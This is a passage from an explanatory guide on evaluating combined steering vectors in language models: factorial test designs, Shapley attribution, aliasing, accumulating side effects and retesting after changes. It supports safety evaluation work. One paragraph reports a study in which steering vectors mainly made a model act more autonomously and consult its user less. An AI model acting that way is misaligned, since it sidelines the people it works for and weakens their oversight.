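Neither order is more correct, since the vectors run at the same time. Averaging over the orders treats them equally and gives shares that add up to the 36 points removed. Economists call this average the Shapley value. With two interventions, it equals what Yates called the main effect, the average of a factor's effect with and without the other factor. With three or more, the two averages can differ, and only the Shapley values always add up to the joint effect.

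This order only affects how credit is divided, but the order in which a developer applies some interventions changes the model itself. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) found that this order made a large difference when combining compression, fact editing and knowledge removal.

An average can hide how much a vector's effect depends on which others are on. A vector that removes 20 points alone but adds 6 when the other is on also averages a 7-point reduction. Another might remove 8 points alone and none in the combination. Its average of 4 is within a 5-point margin, although its effect alone exceeds that margin. To decide whether to switch an intervention off, the studio needs its effect when added last, because switching it off would remove that effect.

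An intervention's effect when added last can also be misleading. Suppose two refusal vectors each cut harmful answers about fraud by 30 points when used alone, and by the same 30 points when used together. Switching off either one while the other stays on changes nothing, so each seems to have no effect, but switching off both raises harmful answers by 30 points.

Measuring interventions separately can also underestimate their effects. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) switched off 11 attention heads, which are parts of a model's attention step, that helped GPT-2 small choose the right name to complete a sentence. The model's preference for the right name started at 2.57. When each head was switched off alone, the reductions added up to 0.67. Switching them all off together lowered the preference by 1.30, because some of the heads were backups that could take over from the others.

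### Which combinations to run

A factorial design tests several factors in combination. Walwyn and colleagues describe a well-known example, ISIS-2, in which 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks received aspirin, a clot-dissolving drug, both or neither. They quote the statistician Ronald Fisher, who wrote that experiments that vary one factor at a time shed "no light whatever" on interactions.

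Suppose the studio has five interventions and ten categories with 433 prompts each. Testing one combination takes 4,330 answers. The table compares three designs:

| Combinations tested | Number | Answers | What they can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32 | 138,560 | Every effect and every interaction |
| A balanced half | 16 | 69,280 | The average effect of each intervention and the interaction of each pair, if larger interactions are negligible |
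| None, all, each alone and each left out | 12 | 51,960 | The joint effect, and each intervention's effect when added first and last |

#### A balanced half

In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) used the half design to test five changes to the architecture and training of a small language model. Sengupta trained the model twice for each of the 16 combinations with one, three or all five changes switched on.

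Testing only some of the combinations makes some effects impossible to separate, which statisticians call aliasing. In the studio's test, the comparison that measures the interaction between the hate speech and violence vectors would split the 16 combinations into the same two groups as the comparison for the three-way interaction among the other interventions. The result would be the sum of the two interactions, and running more prompts on these combinations wouldn't separate them. The average effect of each intervention would likewise be mixed with the four-way interaction among the others.

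Researchers accept aliasing when they expect interactions among three or more factors to be small. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum intervention*, a trial protocol, uses the same design for five components of a programme because its theory predicts no sizeable interactions of this kind. This assumption is riskier for steering, because damage can appear suddenly once the activations have moved far enough. Suppose the game character refuses 40 more prompts in 100 when all five interventions are on, and no smaller combination has any effect. The averages from the half design would show a 5-point effect for each intervention and a 5-point interaction for each pair, on Yates's scale. The developer would see 15 modest effects instead of one large one, unless they also looked at the result for all five together.

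This half also leaves out the unsteered model, and the other half leaves out the combination with every intervention on. The studio needs both, so it should add the missing one, which brings the total to 17 combinations and 73,610 answers.

An intervention's average effect across combinations doesn't show what it will do in a particular one. In Sengupta's study, one of the changes, an attention gate, reduced the model's prediction error by 0.019 when used alone but made no clear difference on average across the 16 combinations. Sengupta could not say whether removing it from the version with all five changes would help, because the design included no combination of four.

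The studio could instead run all 32 combinations with about half as many prompts. According to *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026), the two approaches are equally precise under classical theory when they have the same number of participants. Prompts aren't quite like participants, since each prompt can be run under every combination. Running all 32 combinations would avoid aliasing, but using fewer prompts would cover less of what users might write. The combination with everything on would still need all 433 prompts per category to pass its own equivalence test.

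#### Each alone and each left out

The smallest design shows how each intervention behaves alone and alongside all the others. If the hate speech vector removes 8 points alone but only 1 when added to the other four, at least one of them must be changing its effect, though the design can't show which. The studio could test the hate speech vector with each of the others separately, which would take 1,732 more answers if the studio measures one category.

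The same measurements can also be used to check for interactions among three or more interventions. If only pairs interact, the midpoint between an intervention's effect when applied first and its effect when applied last equals its average effect over all 120 possible orders, so the five midpoints add up to the joint effect. If they clearly don't, at least one interaction must involve three or more interventions.

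*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) points out that only adding components one at a time, or only removing them one at a time from the full set, can't separate their own effects from interactions. Suppose two vectors cut harmful answers about fraud by 20 points together but have no effect alone. Testing each alone would show no effect, while leaving each out in turn would attribute all 20 points to each vector. Comparing the two sets of results would show that the vectors' effects depend on other interventions.

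For a studio that mainly wants to approve one fixed set of interventions, the 12 combinations are probably the best use of testing effort. They include the set users will get and show what would happen if any one intervention failed or the studio switched it off. The full design is better if users or customers can choose their own combinations.

### How steering studies test combinations

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, come close to a factorial design for steering. They tested all 171 pairs of 19 trait vectors, such as humour and sycophancy, in Qwen3-8B. They added both vectors in each pair at layer 20, at the highest strength they had used for single vectors, then compared each trait's score out of 100 with its best score when steered alone.

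In 64 pairs, both traits scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points. In 67 pairs, one trait stayed strong while the other lost more than 20 points. In the remaining 40, both traits lost more than 20 points. None of these 40 pairs included a trait that the model already showed strongly without steering.

These labels don't measure interactions as defined above, because they leave out how each vector alone affects the other trait. In an invented example, the model scores 25 for humour without steering, 80 with the humour vector, 0 with a sombre vector and 55 with both. Humour is 25 points lower with both vectors than with the humour vector alone, so the pair would not count among the 64. But the interaction is 55 − 80 − 0 + 25 = 0, because the sombre vector has the same side effect, a 25-point drop in humour, whether or not the humour vector is on.

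Kang and colleagues tested two of the three possible pairs of their vectors, leaving out brevity with compliance, so their data can't separate an interaction between those two from a three-way interaction. They also combine the behaviour scores into a single harmonic mean, which doesn't show how each behaviour changed. If language success is 0.9 and compliance is 0.5, the harmonic mean of the two is 0.64, the same as if the values were reversed. To assign effects, a developer needs a separate score for each category under every combination of interventions.

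The combined effect of several interventions on a language model is often smaller than the sum of their separate effects. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models two cues about the user and found that the joint effect was about two-thirds of the sum of the separate effects. *PRISM* found that the typical interaction between two instructions was about a third as large as the typical effect of one, but its results don't show how much of that interaction came from the shape of the scoring scale. Both studies changed the text given to the model, so steering vectors may combine differently.

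### Small side effects can add up

Suppose each of the studio's five interventions raises the rate of harmful answers about fraud by 3 percentage points. With a 5-point margin, all five can pass when tested alone. If their effects add, with no interaction, the five together raise the rate by 15 points, three times the margin.

If each effect raised or lowered the rate by 3 points at random, the effects might partly cancel, but the typical total would still be 3 × √5, or about 6.7 points, which is outside the margin.

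Side effects of different interventions may push behaviour in the same direction more often than chance would predict. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found that all five vectors it tested, whatever trait they targeted, mainly made the model act more on its own and consult the user less. The persistence vector changed measured autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations but measured persistence by only 0.52. The shared pattern of elaborate or terse answers that Ong and colleagues found could also make side effects accumulate.

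A similar problem affects tests for interactions that check whether combining two interventions has a larger effect than either one alone. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) proves that the combined effect can be larger without any interaction. If one intervention raises fraud by 3 points and another raises harassment by 3, the total change across the two categories is √(3² + 3²) = 4.2, compared with 3 for each intervention alone.

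Testing all five interventions together against the unsteered model takes fewer prompts and is more reliable than trying to guarantee the total by giving each intervention a 1-point margin. With that margin, the studio would need about 10,800 prompts per category instead of 433, and an interaction could still push the total past 5 points.

Interventions that pass a selectivity test together may not be selective separately. If one raises the fraud rate by 8 points and another lowers it by 8, the pair passes, but each would fail alone.

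### What to retest after a change

After any change, the studio has to test the new combination on every category, including those the older interventions target. If the model, prompts and judge stay the same, the studio can reuse the results for any combination that the change did not affect. The table assumes that the studio started with the 12-combination design and wants to keep the same kind of design.

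| Change | Results it can reuse | Combinations to run | New answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one intervention | None, the other four alone, and the four together | 4 | 17,320 |
| Retune one intervention | None, the other four alone, and the four together | 6 | 25,980 |
| Add a sixth intervention | None, the original five alone, and the five together | 7 | 30,310 |

The studio needs fewer answers if it only checks whether the new set passes. After removing one intervention, it already has the result, because the original design tested the other four together. After adding or retuning an intervention, it must test one new combination, which takes 4,330 answers. A half design made up of combinations with one, three or five interventions on would not have tested the remaining four together, so the studio would have needed a new test after a removal.

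Adding a vector can require more than these minimum retests. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that developers may have to retune the overall strength each time the number of vectors changes. If the studio changes the strength of all six interventions, it can reuse only the results for the unsteered model. It also needs new test prompts if it used the old results to choose the new strengths.

Some methods make later interventions depend on earlier ones. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) train each new vector on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations that the earlier vectors have shifted. They vary the strength of the earlier vectors during training, so a small change in strength may do little harm. But if the studio replaces an earlier vector with one pointing in a different direction, it may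 have to retrain every later vector before retesting the set.
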